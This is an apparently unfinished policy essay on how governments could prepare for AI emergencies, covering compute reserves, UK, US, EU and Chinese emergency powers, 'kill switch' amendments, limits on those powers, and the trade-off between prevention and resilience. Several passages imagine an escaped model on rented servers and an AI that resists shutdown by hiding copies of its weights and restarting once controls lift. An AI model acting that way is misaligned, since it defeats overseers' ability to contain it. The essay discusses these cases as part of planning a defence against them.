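A government could buy machines and keep them idle, pay for the right to interrupt ordinary users of shared machines, or sign advance contracts with cloud companies. The National Science and Technology Council leaned towards shared machines but also wanted to explore paying cloud companies. Under the shared approach, the government would fund some extra capacity when a laboratory installed a new supercomputer. Ordinary users could use that capacity until an emergency, when the laboratory would hand over a much larger share of the machine.

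| Design | Cost in a quiet year | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle government machines | Full cost of the chips | Ready at once, and easy to isolate | Chips fall behind newer ones while doing nothing |
| Right to interrupt shared machines | Cost of the extra capacity | Ordinary users benefit between emergencies | Interrupts other work, and many outsiders have access |
| Advance contracts with cloud companies | A retainer | Large capacity for little money | Depends on the company keeping its promise |

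A rough example with illustrative figures, not quoted prices, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that a chip rents for $3 an hour, that a cloud company will hold 10,000 chips on call for a retainer of 10% of their full rental price, and that it charges double when the government calls on them because it has to turn away other customers.

| Arrangement for 10,000 chips | Calculation | Cost for the year |
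|---|---|---|
| Idle all year | 10,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 | $262.8 million |
| On call, never used | 10% of $262.8 million | $26.3 million |
| On call, used for 30 days | $26.3 million + 10,000 × 720 hours × $6 | $69.5 million |

The first figure is based on the rental price, which slightly overstates the cost of an idle chip because a chip that is switched off uses no electricity. Even so, the contract is cheaper unless the government uses the chips for more than about 164 days a year. A different rental price wouldn't change that, because every figure would change in proportion. The retainer matters more, but for a single 30-day call it could rise to about 84% before idle machines became cheaper.

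The contract is cheaper partly because it is only a promise. In an emergency, a cloud company might rather pay a penalty than cut off its biggest customers, and officials could then force it to hand over chips only if their emergency powers allowed it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned in its comments for the blueprint that a crisis may disrupt the machines that make up the reserve. In an AI incident, the escaped model could be running in the cloud company's own data centres, or the company could be the developer under investigation. Contracts with several companies would reduce that risk.

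The need to test suspect models is the best argument for the government owning some machines. Officials would want to run such a model on a cluster with no outside connection, not on one that thousands of university researchers log into. This cluster can be small. The 3,000 test runs in the earlier example would take about two days on 500 chips, which would cost around $13 million a year at the assumed price. The chips needn't sit idle, since the government's AI testing centre could use them for its ordinary work. Replacing a widely used service might take thousands of chips for weeks, but the government could rely on contracts for that.

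### Whether the consortium's speed makes a reserve unnecessary

In March 2020 there was no reserve, but the organisers still brought together some of the world's most powerful computers in about a week. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that future organisers would manage the same, and that the government should not pay for a reserve.

Taylor's account partly supports the sceptic. He attributes the speed to trust and to keeping the legal agreements light, which let the consortium start "in days, rather than years". But he says the trust came from the years his White House office had spent working with the same agencies and companies on a national computing strategy. A similar consortium for quantum technology, which he helped to build from scratch, took three years. The National Science and Technology Council likewise credits existing investments and a shared sense of urgency. So the organisers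 of 2020 did rely on earlier preparation, although nobody had called it a reserve.

The council replies to the sceptic that improvising delayed other research and left the consortium without proper agreements. The point about delayed research is the weaker one. A reserve with 20% extra capacity would still interrupt users during an emergency. It would compensate them beforehand, because over five years a machine that is 20% larger gives its users an extra year's worth of the original machine's time. That may be fair, but if emergencies are rare, letting some research wait could be cheaper.

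The missing agreements are a much better reason to prepare. Everyone in the consortium wanted to defeat the same virus, and the research was open, so a statement of good intentions was enough. In an AI emergency, the government might ask a company to run a competitor's secret model on machines the company wants to use to check its own models. The company's lawyers would want to know who pays if the model escapes again. Working that out could easily take longer than the nine days between Gil's approach to the White House and the first project.

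Agreements are also the cheapest part of the council's plan. The council estimated in 2021 that the office and the connecting software would cost $4 million a year, excluding any retainers. That is less than 2% of the cost of the 10,000 idle chips in the example. A government that doubts the need for a large reserve could still pay for the office and software, and use the yearly exercise to find out whether suppliers would release their machines.

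## The case for emergency powers passed in advance, and for limits on them

A supplier may break its contract to provide computing power, or a model's owner may refuse to let a reservist examine it, so officials need a legal power to compel companies to help. Supporters of dormant powers want legislatures to pass them before an emergency, because drafting and debating a law could take longer than the emergency. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that Britain could not have designed or carried out its 1939 War Book, a plan for putting the country on a war footing, without emergency powers that already existed.

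The main worry about such powers is that officials will use them when there is no emergency, or keep using them after one has ended.

### The British proposal

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that studies extreme risks, proposed giving the government emergency powers over AI companies. Its report made 34 proposals for an AI bill that the British government had long delayed. Gevao summarises the main ones in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. During a crisis, the government could obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. At other times, companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. The summary does not give a precise trigger for the powers or a time limit on them.

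Restricting access is simple when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can suspend one customer, one feature or the whole service. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a minor precedent from February 2024, when Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. A power to restrict access would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. It would also fail against the escaped model on rented servers, because the developer no longer controls it. Officials would have to give the order to the cloud provider, so a statute would need to cover cloud providers as well as AI developers.

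Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the CLTR report, told TIME that officials who rely on laws 20 or 50 years old may pull levers that are "not really attached to anything" when they need to act within hours. He also gave a political reason for the proposal. He assumes that governments will not regulate AI models strictly, so more dangerous models will be in wider use than he would like, and the country should prepare for that. Emergency powers should be easier to pass than strict regulation, because companies would bear most of the cost only if an emergency happened.

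### What British law already allows

Shaffer Shane did not name the old laws, but the UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* fits the description. For local planning, the Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. According to the UK government's *The Amber Book*, the emergency powers in a separate part of the Act let ministers make temporary regulations containing anything an Act of Parliament could. The action must be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and existing law must be insufficient. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them.

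Under current law, a minister could therefore probably order a British data centre to shut down if a system inside it were threatening the power supply. CLTR's claim, which Gevao quotes, that the government "does not have the necessary powers" is too strong as a statement about the law. It is more convincing as a statement about readiness, because lawyers would have to write the regulations during the emergency and the data centre might have no safe way to carry out the order.

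The Act is also poorly suited to finding out whether there is an emergency. An official who has only an unusual report, and wants a company's logs to investigate it, may be unable to show that anything threatens serious damage. Many leading developers are American, and a British order has limited force over servers in the United States. CLTR's proposal would have the same difficulty with servers abroad, though a company with British offices and customers would have reasons to comply.

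No British government used the emergency part of the Act in its first twenty years. In 2020 ministers asked Parliament for a separate Coronavirus Act instead. One possible reason is that a power to do almost anything is politically hard to use, which would favour a narrower power written for AI.

The government has some chances to add one. MLex's *UK resilience planning to consider more emergency powers over companies* (2025) reports that a government plan raised the possibility of new powers over critical infrastructure companies, for use in emergencies or when a company behaves recklessly. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* asks for the public's views ahead of a 2027 review of the Act.

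### The shutdown amendments

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, because he and some other MPs did not want to wait for an AI bill. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records him telling the Commons that there is "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs, including Conservatives, and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment. The government did not endorse it.

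The text is in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- a relevant network or information system has suffered a security failure or breakdown
- an AI system that a data centre has "used or deployed" caused it or contributed to it
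- there is a reasonable likelihood of catastrophic harm, such as large-scale disruption to essential services

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises, which would deal with much of the readiness problem. If the minister enforced the rules by closing a building or turning off a system, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. However, the amendment sets no end date for a shutdown.

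The amendment's trigger also has a gap. The text defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The model on rented servers escaped before its release, so on a plain reading the minister could not use the power against it. The minister could act only after a network failure, and only if an AI system in wide or essential use had contributed to it. The text mentions the development of superintelligent AI only as a subject for the minister's six-monthly reports, although Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, said the amendment would help if someone were developing such AI on British soil.

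The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Sobel wrote an article for PoliticsHome urging the House of Lords to take it up. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The government put forward its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to establish how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and that later regulations will set out the details. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that officials would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This comes close to the power to obtain information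 that CLTR asked for, and it would nominally cover foreign developers too.

### Powers in the United States, the EU and China

US presidents have many emergency statutes, but Congress wrote them with other threats in mind. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers unusual threats that come largely from abroad, so it would fit a foreign state's attack better than an accident in California. The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, though lawyers could argue about whether a data centre counts as one. The Federal Power Act has a procedure for grid emergencies, but it covers computer failures only if a malicious act or a solar storm caused them. The procedure might therefore not cover a blackout that an AI system caused without anyone intending it.

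The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would create a shutdown power. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described the bill in September 2026 as being at a very early stage. Wasinger and Yang's proposed shutdown authority has more safeguards than the British amendment because it requires independent verification of the threat and expires automatically.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No one has to declare an emergency first, so the Commission can act before there is any damage. But it would rely on the provider to carry out the request, and a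 fine imposed months later would come too late to stop a model that had to be shut down immediately.

China's emergency law divides a response into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Non-binding official guidelines sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require each leading developer to keep a "frontier safety policy" that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specifies the safeguards the developer will apply when a model crosses one. A test result, rather than an accident, would then usually trigger the response. In an emergency, the developer would suspend or restrict access to the model, and cloud providers could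 cut off its hardware. Much of this is prevention, which the team says interests it more than emergency response.

Chinese regulators have shown they can restrict an AI system quickly. In March 2026 they limited the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned companies and government agencies because of worries about data security. The state controls those organisations, so this is weak evidence of how quickly it could stop a privately controlled model.

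| Power | Trigger | Holder | Permitted action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage | Ministers | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval |
| UK: amendment NC12 (proposed) | AI contributes to a failure that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Shut down data centres or AI systems | None |
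| US: International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Unusual threat from abroad | President | Block transactions and freeze property with a foreign interest | One year, renewable |
| US: Communications Act | War or threat of war | President | Close or take over communications facilities | Six months after the threat ends |
| US: Federal Power Act | Attack or solar storm that endangers the grid | Energy secretary, after a written finding by the president | Give orders to grid owners, operators and users | 15 days, renewable |
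| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | Commission considers action necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Ask a provider to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| China: frontier safety policies (proposed) | Model crosses a capability threshold | Developer, under a policy that regulators require | Add safeguards, or suspend or restrict access | None |

The three measures written for AI have no end date. That is normal for product regulation such as the EU's, but strange for a last-resort power to shut down data centres, because the older emergency laws all have end dates.

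### Agreements drafted before a crisis

National powers are of limited use when the model, the developer and the damage are in different countries. In March 2026 Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, proposed that governments draft international agreements in advance and keep them ready for a crisis. It expects decision-makers to have little time after a disaster and thinks they should not have to negotiate from scratch.

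Its main example is hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs are refrigerants that replaced ozone-destroying chemicals but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led group had fully drafted an amendment to phase them down years before other countries were willing to sign. When political support arrived in 2016, the parties could adopt what became the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly.

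Chatham House sets out three requirements for an AI agreement. The first draft should settle its scope and main obligations, its parts should be separate so that negotiators can choose the ones that fit the crisis, and existing bodies should be ready to monitor and enforce it. Governments could leave disputes over enforcement, sovereignty and who pays until they approve the agreement. That would make drafting easier, but these disputes are the most likely to delay signing after a disaster.

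The HFC example partly supports this argument, since it shows that a ready text can save time once countries want an agreement. But no sudden disaster led to the Kigali Amendment, and the Montreal Protocol already had members, a fund and an amendment procedure, which an AI treaty would have to start without. The example is therefore better evidence for extending existing institutions, which Chatham House also recommends. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

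Chatham House proposes national laws granting emergency powers that start automatically when specified conditions occur. Governments could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to court oversight and strict transparency requirements. An automatic start would save time and prevent officials from inventing an emergency. But it requires a trigger that someone can measure without much judgement, and nobody has a good one for AI yet.

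Companies can also prepare for the politics after a disaster, and Chatham House addresses its advice to both companies and governments. A developer whose model had just caused the disaster would have an interest in being the first to offer legislators a finished draft bill.

### Cato's four limits

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that plans for AI emergencies could make emergency rule seem normal before any emergency had happened. Its argument concerns US state governors, who can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property after declaring a disaster. Many state laws define a disaster so broadly that any man-made event threatening life or property qualifies. Public fear might make these powers easier to use. In a poll that Cato cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and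 another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely.

Cato does not want to abolish emergency powers. It wants legislatures to limit them in four ways:

- **Objective trigger.** A governor needs verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning is not enough on its own.
- **Early ratification.** The declaration lapses unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
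- **Fixed duration.** It ends on a set date, and each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence.
- **Narrow scope.** The law lists the tools available for an AI incident and leaves out the most sweeping, such as taking over property or suspending unrelated laws.

The evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also passed limits. Cato argues that these reforms were more partisan than they needed to be because they came only after governors had used the powers.

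These cases are good evidence for early ratification and a fixed duration, but weaker evidence about the trigger. The pandemic was real, and the disputes Cato describes were about how long the powers lasted and how far they reached, so they don't show that having an independent body certify the emergency first would have prevented abuse. The comparison with AI is also limited because COVID-19 rules affected nearly everyone. A governor who kept one data centre closed for months would affect far fewer voters than one who kept restaurants closed, so there would be less pressure to reopen it, and automatic expiry might matter even more.

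Ratification would also work differently in Britain. A US governor may face a legislature that the other party controls, while a British minister normally belongs to the party with a majority in the Commons. Parliament would probably approve most emergency orders, so the courts would have to do more to check ministers' use of emergency powers.

CLTR, Chatham House and Cato all want legislators to write the rules before a crisis, so a government could accept the case for dormant powers and still adopt most of Cato's limits. They disagree more about breadth. CLTR would let the government direct companies' actions, which could cover almost anything, while Cato wants a short list of permitted tools. The British shutdown amendment would let a minister with reasonable grounds decide that the trigger has occurred, whereas Cato suggests giving that decision to an independent technical body.

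### A disputed grid failure

Suppose the power fails across a region of four million people on a winter evening. The grid operator uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand, and its records show the agent disconnected several substations a few minutes earlier. The developer denies that its model was at fault. It says someone stole an employee's password and told the agent to disconnect them. Hospitals, banks and other grid operators use the same model.

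The operator can switch off its own agent without any emergency power, and it should do so whoever is right. Chatham House describes a similar order of events in the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. A security researcher stopped the spread that same evening by buying a domain name, and governments only later formally attributed the attack to a group with links to North Korea.

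Investigators then need the developer's logs. Under Cato's trigger, officials may use emergency powers only after an independent finding, so a developer that holds the evidence for that finding can delay the powers by withholding its logs. Reporting rules might not help, because a developer that sincerely believes its model was not involved may think it has nothing to report, whatever the deadline. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents.

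CLTR has the better answer on this point. The power to demand records should have a much lower trigger than the power to shut something down. It could apply, for example, when the model was running in a system that failed. Handing over logs does the company little harm if investigators keep them confidential, so Cato's worry about governors taking over property applies much less to this power.

The harder decision is whether to suspend the model for other customers. Suspension costs money even if the developer is right, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is at fault, multiplied by the damage avoided if it is, exceeds the cost. Suppose suspending the model at all grid operators would cost $1 million a day and, if the model is at fault, avoid $100 million a day in damage. Officials should then suspend it if they think the chance that it is at fault is more than 1%. If extending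 the suspension to hospitals, banks and everyone else would cost another $19 million a day and avoid another $100 million, they should extend it only if they think the chance is more than 19%.

Although the figures are invented, the calculation shows that a minister can reasonably use a narrow power on weak evidence but should need stronger evidence to use one as broad as CLTR's. A legislature would therefore be wrong to set one standard of proof for every emergency measure. Officials' estimates may also be biased, because a governor whose state has just had a blackout would often rather blame an AI company than the state's maintenance of its substations. This is a good reason to involve an independent body even when little evidence is required.

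Cato says its limits would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours. But a technical body may need much longer to reach a finding. The grounding of US flights in November 2026, for example, took nearly three weeks to explain fully. If the grid failure took as long to explain, a legislature with a 14-day limit would have to vote without knowing the cause.

A law could deal with this by separating the first order from its extension. A minister or governor could suspend grid operators' use of the model for three days on reasonable grounds. Extending the order, or applying it to other customers, would require a preliminary finding from the independent body and then a vote. If the developer turned out to be right about the stolen password, a court could award compensation, as the British amendment would allow in some cases. Without the possibility of compensation, a company might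 resist even a sensible order because it would bear the whole cost if the government turned out to be wrong.

It is less clear who could make the finding. Chatham House wants national AI safety institutes to become the technical authorities in a crisis. The institutes already have agreements with leading developers, which give them access but may make them less willing to offend those companies. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for Britain's AI Security Institute. If the developer is American and the blackout is in Europe, a finding by one side's institute may not convince the other. Chatham House recommends joint investigations by allied countries, partly because the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 damaged international cooperation. In the grid case, the institutes would have to agree on methods and access to the developer's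 logs before the blackout, because they would have only three days to produce even a preliminary finding.

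## The case for spending on prevention or general resilience instead

Response teams, reserved chips and emergency powers deal with an emergency after it has begun. Some people would rather spend the money on keeping AI systems under control in the first place. Others would spend it on power, water, health and communications systems that can withstand failures from any cause.

### Emergencies that nobody can contain

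Prevention matters most for emergencies that responders could not end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several courses the world could take on advanced AI and argues that all but one appear to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The exception is "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments gain the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then do so.

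Gruetzemacher says there is little work on managing loss of control because people assume it is unmanageable, a view he attributes to the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He partly agrees, since he thinks regaining control would be impossible in some scenarios, making a response plan for them pointless. Even where control is recoverable, he expects an AI system that resists to be very hard to remove. For example, it might hide pieces of its weights on many people's phones and computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when reports suggest that officials are lifting their emergency measures.

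Openly released models are a simpler case, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can keep their best models on their own servers, but that only delays wide access to comparable models. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that Chinese and openly released models are about eight months behind the best American ones. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

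This weakens the case for response teams, but it is also a problem for prevention, which has to work for every capable developer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that relying only on controls over what AI models can do becomes less feasible as the cost of developing them falls.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be a reliable answer to a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Supporters of prevention can cite its view that preventing such a spread is of paramount importance, while supporters of response capacity can cite its view that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis and urgently need research into better options. However, the paper's conclusion is about a system that has already spread worldwide, and a response team might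 stop a system before then, for example by closing a cloud account on the first night.

Whether to spend on prevention or response depends heavily on how often responders would succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dangerous escape in a given year, and responders could contain one escape in ten. The chance of an uncontained escape is then 9%. Halving the chance of an escape would cut that to 4.5%, but doubling the responders' success rate would cut it only to 8%. If responders could already contain four escapes in ten, the chance of an uncontained escape would be 6%. Halving the chance of an escape would cut that to 3%, while doubling the success rate would cut it to 2%, so improving response would reduce the risk more for the same money. Nobody knows the real success rate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not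 yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

Officials may also shut a system down too late, even if the shutdown works. The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that nobody wants to press an all-or-nothing button too early, and there is always a reason to wait for one more analysis. Whoever is in charge when time runs out then has to make a snap decision. This is a good argument against plans that consist of one drastic step, but a weaker one against a narrow first step, such as suspending grid operators' use of a model for three days.

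Even the strongest supporters of prevention want some capacity in place before a crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* urges the US national security community to help build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. An emergency shutdown would require much of the same capability, including knowledge of where the chips are and the authority to switch them off. The main difference is that supporters of prevention would use it before a dangerous model exists.

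### Whether a promised rescue makes developers careless

Another argument for prevention is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A bank whose lenders expect a government rescue can borrow cheaply, so its shareholders can make riskier bets and leave taxpayers with part of the losses. Subsidised flood insurance can also encourage people to build on land that floods.

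AI developers are only partly comparable to banks. A bank rescue pays the bank's debts, while an AI response team protects the public, much as a fire brigade protects the neighbours of a burning factory. The developer gains only to the extent that it would otherwise have paid for the damage or lost customers over it.

That gain could still be enough to change its behaviour. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 5% to 1%. An escape does $1 billion of damage, and the developer has to pay a tenth of it. The safeguard saves the developer $4 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. If a government response team then cuts the damage from an escape to $200 million, the safeguard saves the developer only $800,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer drops it.

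| Arrangement | Yearly chance of an escape | Damage per escape | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard only | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Response team only | 5% | $200 million | $10 million |
| Both | 1% | $200 million | $2 million |

With these invented figures, the public pays for a response team and is no safer than before. The government could avoid this by fining the developer for any escape, however little damage it does. A fixed fine of $100 million would make the safeguard worth buying again.

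It is hard to say whether developers would behave this way, because no government seems to run a response service that they could count on. They also have reasons to be careless without one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) borrows the term "security externality" from research after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The term describes cases where a company's actions create a vulnerability that harms others. A developer that would pay for only a small part of the damage has little reason to be careful, whether or not a response team exists. Refusing to fund the team would then leave the public unprotected without making the developer much more careful.

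The comparison with banks and flood insurance fits better if the government promises to pay for damage. Jackson wants liability and insurance rules that encourage companies to become more resilient, but he warns that a very large AI incident could exceed what private insurers can cover. If the government agreed to pay for all damage above a certain amount, companies could ignore the worst outcomes when deciding how careful to be. The government should therefore charge for that promise or offer it only to companies that meet safety standards.

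Moral hazard could also affect governments. Fist and colleagues say resilience would let AI advance further before a government needed to slow it down, which they see as an advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem without restricting the pace of AI development. If a government uses all the extra protection to allow riskier systems, people get the benefits of those systems sooner but are no safer. The same could happen with response teams, so this is no reason to prefer general resilience.

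### Services that keep working whatever the cause

Jackson bases his case for resilience on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents" in high-risk technologies. In a complex system, failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly linked, the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson expects more such accidents as companies connect fast-acting AI agents to systems that are already complex. He does not oppose prevention, but he thinks it cannot be enough.

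Most resilience measures help before anyone knows the cause of an incident. In the disputed grid failure, hospitals would need generators whether the AI agent malfunctioned or someone with a stolen password gave it orders.

Many of the measures would be useful even if an AI emergency never happens. Fist and colleagues recommend spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new diseases, which would add genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients. They also want stockpiles of respirators and factories that can quickly start making medicines for a new threat, which, like the early-warning system, would help in a natural epidemic.

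Many of Jackson's recommendations are fairly ordinary. People who let an AI agent manage their money could keep some in an account it can't reach. A company could limit how many orders an agent places per hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn one order into thousands. Infrastructure operators could keep the ability to run their systems by hand, although he acknowledges that maintaining that ability alongside automation has real costs.

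He also makes a competitive argument for spending on resilience, which may appeal to governments with little interest in safety. In his example, which uses illustrative figures, two countries face AI accident costs nearly as large as the benefits of AI. The second country gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs, and it eventually overtakes the first.

Gruetzemacher gives a different reason to invest in resilience. Officials might have to cut networks or electricity to contain an AI system, and they will be more willing to do so if people can still get food and medicine. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work. This kind of resilience would make the authority to order a shutdown more useful, because a minister who expects hospitals to lose electricity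 may never use it.

He also uses "resilience" for AI-specific measures, so his framework only partly supports general spending. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical off switches that software cannot override. These measures would keep a dangerous system containable. They would need significant resources, and he does not know which organisation could manage the work.

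Bernardi and colleagues propose a broader approach called societal adaptation. They assume that a given AI capability will spread and ask how society can reduce the harm, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. For a water company facing AI-assisted hackers, that might mean keeping its pumps off the internet, detecting intruders, and having tankers ready if the supply fails. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, and think that work on the most advanced systems has focused too heavily on those controls.

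Evidence that such measures would work against AI is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. It is also uncertain whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. Jackson deliberately sets aside the most extreme scenarios, so he does not answer people whose main fear is extinction. General resilience is also such a broad category that a government could relabel almost any public works project as preparation for AI.

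### Tasks that general agencies cannot do

Jackson himself describes a case in which general agencies would struggle. A blackout caused by an AI system may look like one caused by a thunderstorm, but clearing fallen trees and repairing cables will not end it. Someone may have to shut down the AI system and then clear bad data out of the power company's computers. If the system runs in a data centre with many other customers, it may be hard to tell which customer's system is responsible. Jackson warns that, without preparation, responders might not work out in time what to switch off.

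Ten tasks that could come up in a large AI emergency divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Type | Who has most of the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Restore electricity | General | Grid operators |
| Treat the injured | General | Hospitals and ambulance services |
| Distribute food, water and medicine | General | Emergency managers |
| Keep emergency communications working | General | Telecoms companies and emergency services |
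| Warn and inform the public | General | National and local government |
| Isolate networks and repair software | General | Cybersecurity agencies and network owners |
| Establish whether an AI system is responsible | AI-specific | AI investigators with access to logs |
| Examine a model's weights for a fault or backdoor | AI-specific | Safety researchers |
| Stop a training run and preserve the evidence | AI-specific | The developer's engineers |
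| Find and remove copies of a model | AI-specific | AI and forensic specialists working with cloud providers |

The general tasks would probably employ far more people and save most of the lives in a blackout. But they may depend on the specialist tasks. For example, engineers can restart a grid, but it will fail again if a faulty AI agent still controls the substations.

Good fallbacks reduce this dependence, because an operator that can run the grid by hand can do without its AI agent. However, switching the agent off would not stop an escaped model on rented servers from attacking other systems. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants playing the president's senior security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution emerged as a key need. General emergency agencies would be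 little help with attribution.

The specialists needn't cost much by the standards of national infrastructure. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre, and cite an earlier proposal for 184 staff. The recommended budget is only slightly more than they would spend on the early-warning system for diseases. The United States could easily afford both at those prices. A small country might reasonably put most of its money into backup power and medical supplies, and arrange to borrow AI specialists from an ally. It would need to arrange this before an emergency, because the ally might want to keep its specialists at home during one.

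## What to prepare for when the crisis cannot be predicted

A government has to decide which emergencies its specialists, chips and backup generators are for. Capacity built for one scenario may fail in another. For instance, a team trained to find a backdoor in a power company's model might be little help if someone used a different model to make a pathogen. But a team that trains for every crisis gets little practice at any of them, and a plan that covers everything may contain little beyond an instruction to cooperate.

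### The British plan for influenza

Britain spent years preparing for the wrong pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) found that officials had planned around two disease scenarios. One was an influenza pandemic, which in the 2019 version would kill 820,000 people. The other was a new infectious disease, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which would kill 200. COVID-19 fit neither scenario because it was a new disease that spread on the scale of influenza.

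The gap mattered because officials expected contact tracing to stop the small outbreak but had no expectation of stopping the large one. The 2011 influenza strategy assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. As a result, neither scenario included border screening, quarantine and contact tracing for a pandemic. Officials had thought the strategy adaptable ("ready for flu, ready for anything"), but the government effectively abandoned it in 2020 and improvised a lockdown.

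Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the risk assessments, told the inquiry that she did not have enough staff to plan for several pandemic scenarios. The Treasury likewise said it could not write detailed plans for every contingency. Hallett accepts that no strategy can cover everything, but she thinks SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She wants planners to use a range of scenarios and give less weight to how likely each one seems.

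Planning for more scenarios might not have been enough. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that assuming the disease would spread was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming it. But if he is right, planning for ten scenarios with the same assumption would have failed in the same way. The case is better evidence that a bad assumption can go unnoticed when planners use a single scenario than that using more scenarios produces a good response.

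The comparison with AI is also imperfect because British planners could have learned from SARS and MERS, while AI planners have only small incidents to learn from. This makes estimates of likelihood even less reliable for AI, but it also makes it harder to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

Several witnesses thought it better to rely less on plans. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, said the department had been "overreliant on plans" and now thought more about flexible capabilities it could combine to suit the disease.

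### Planning by capability

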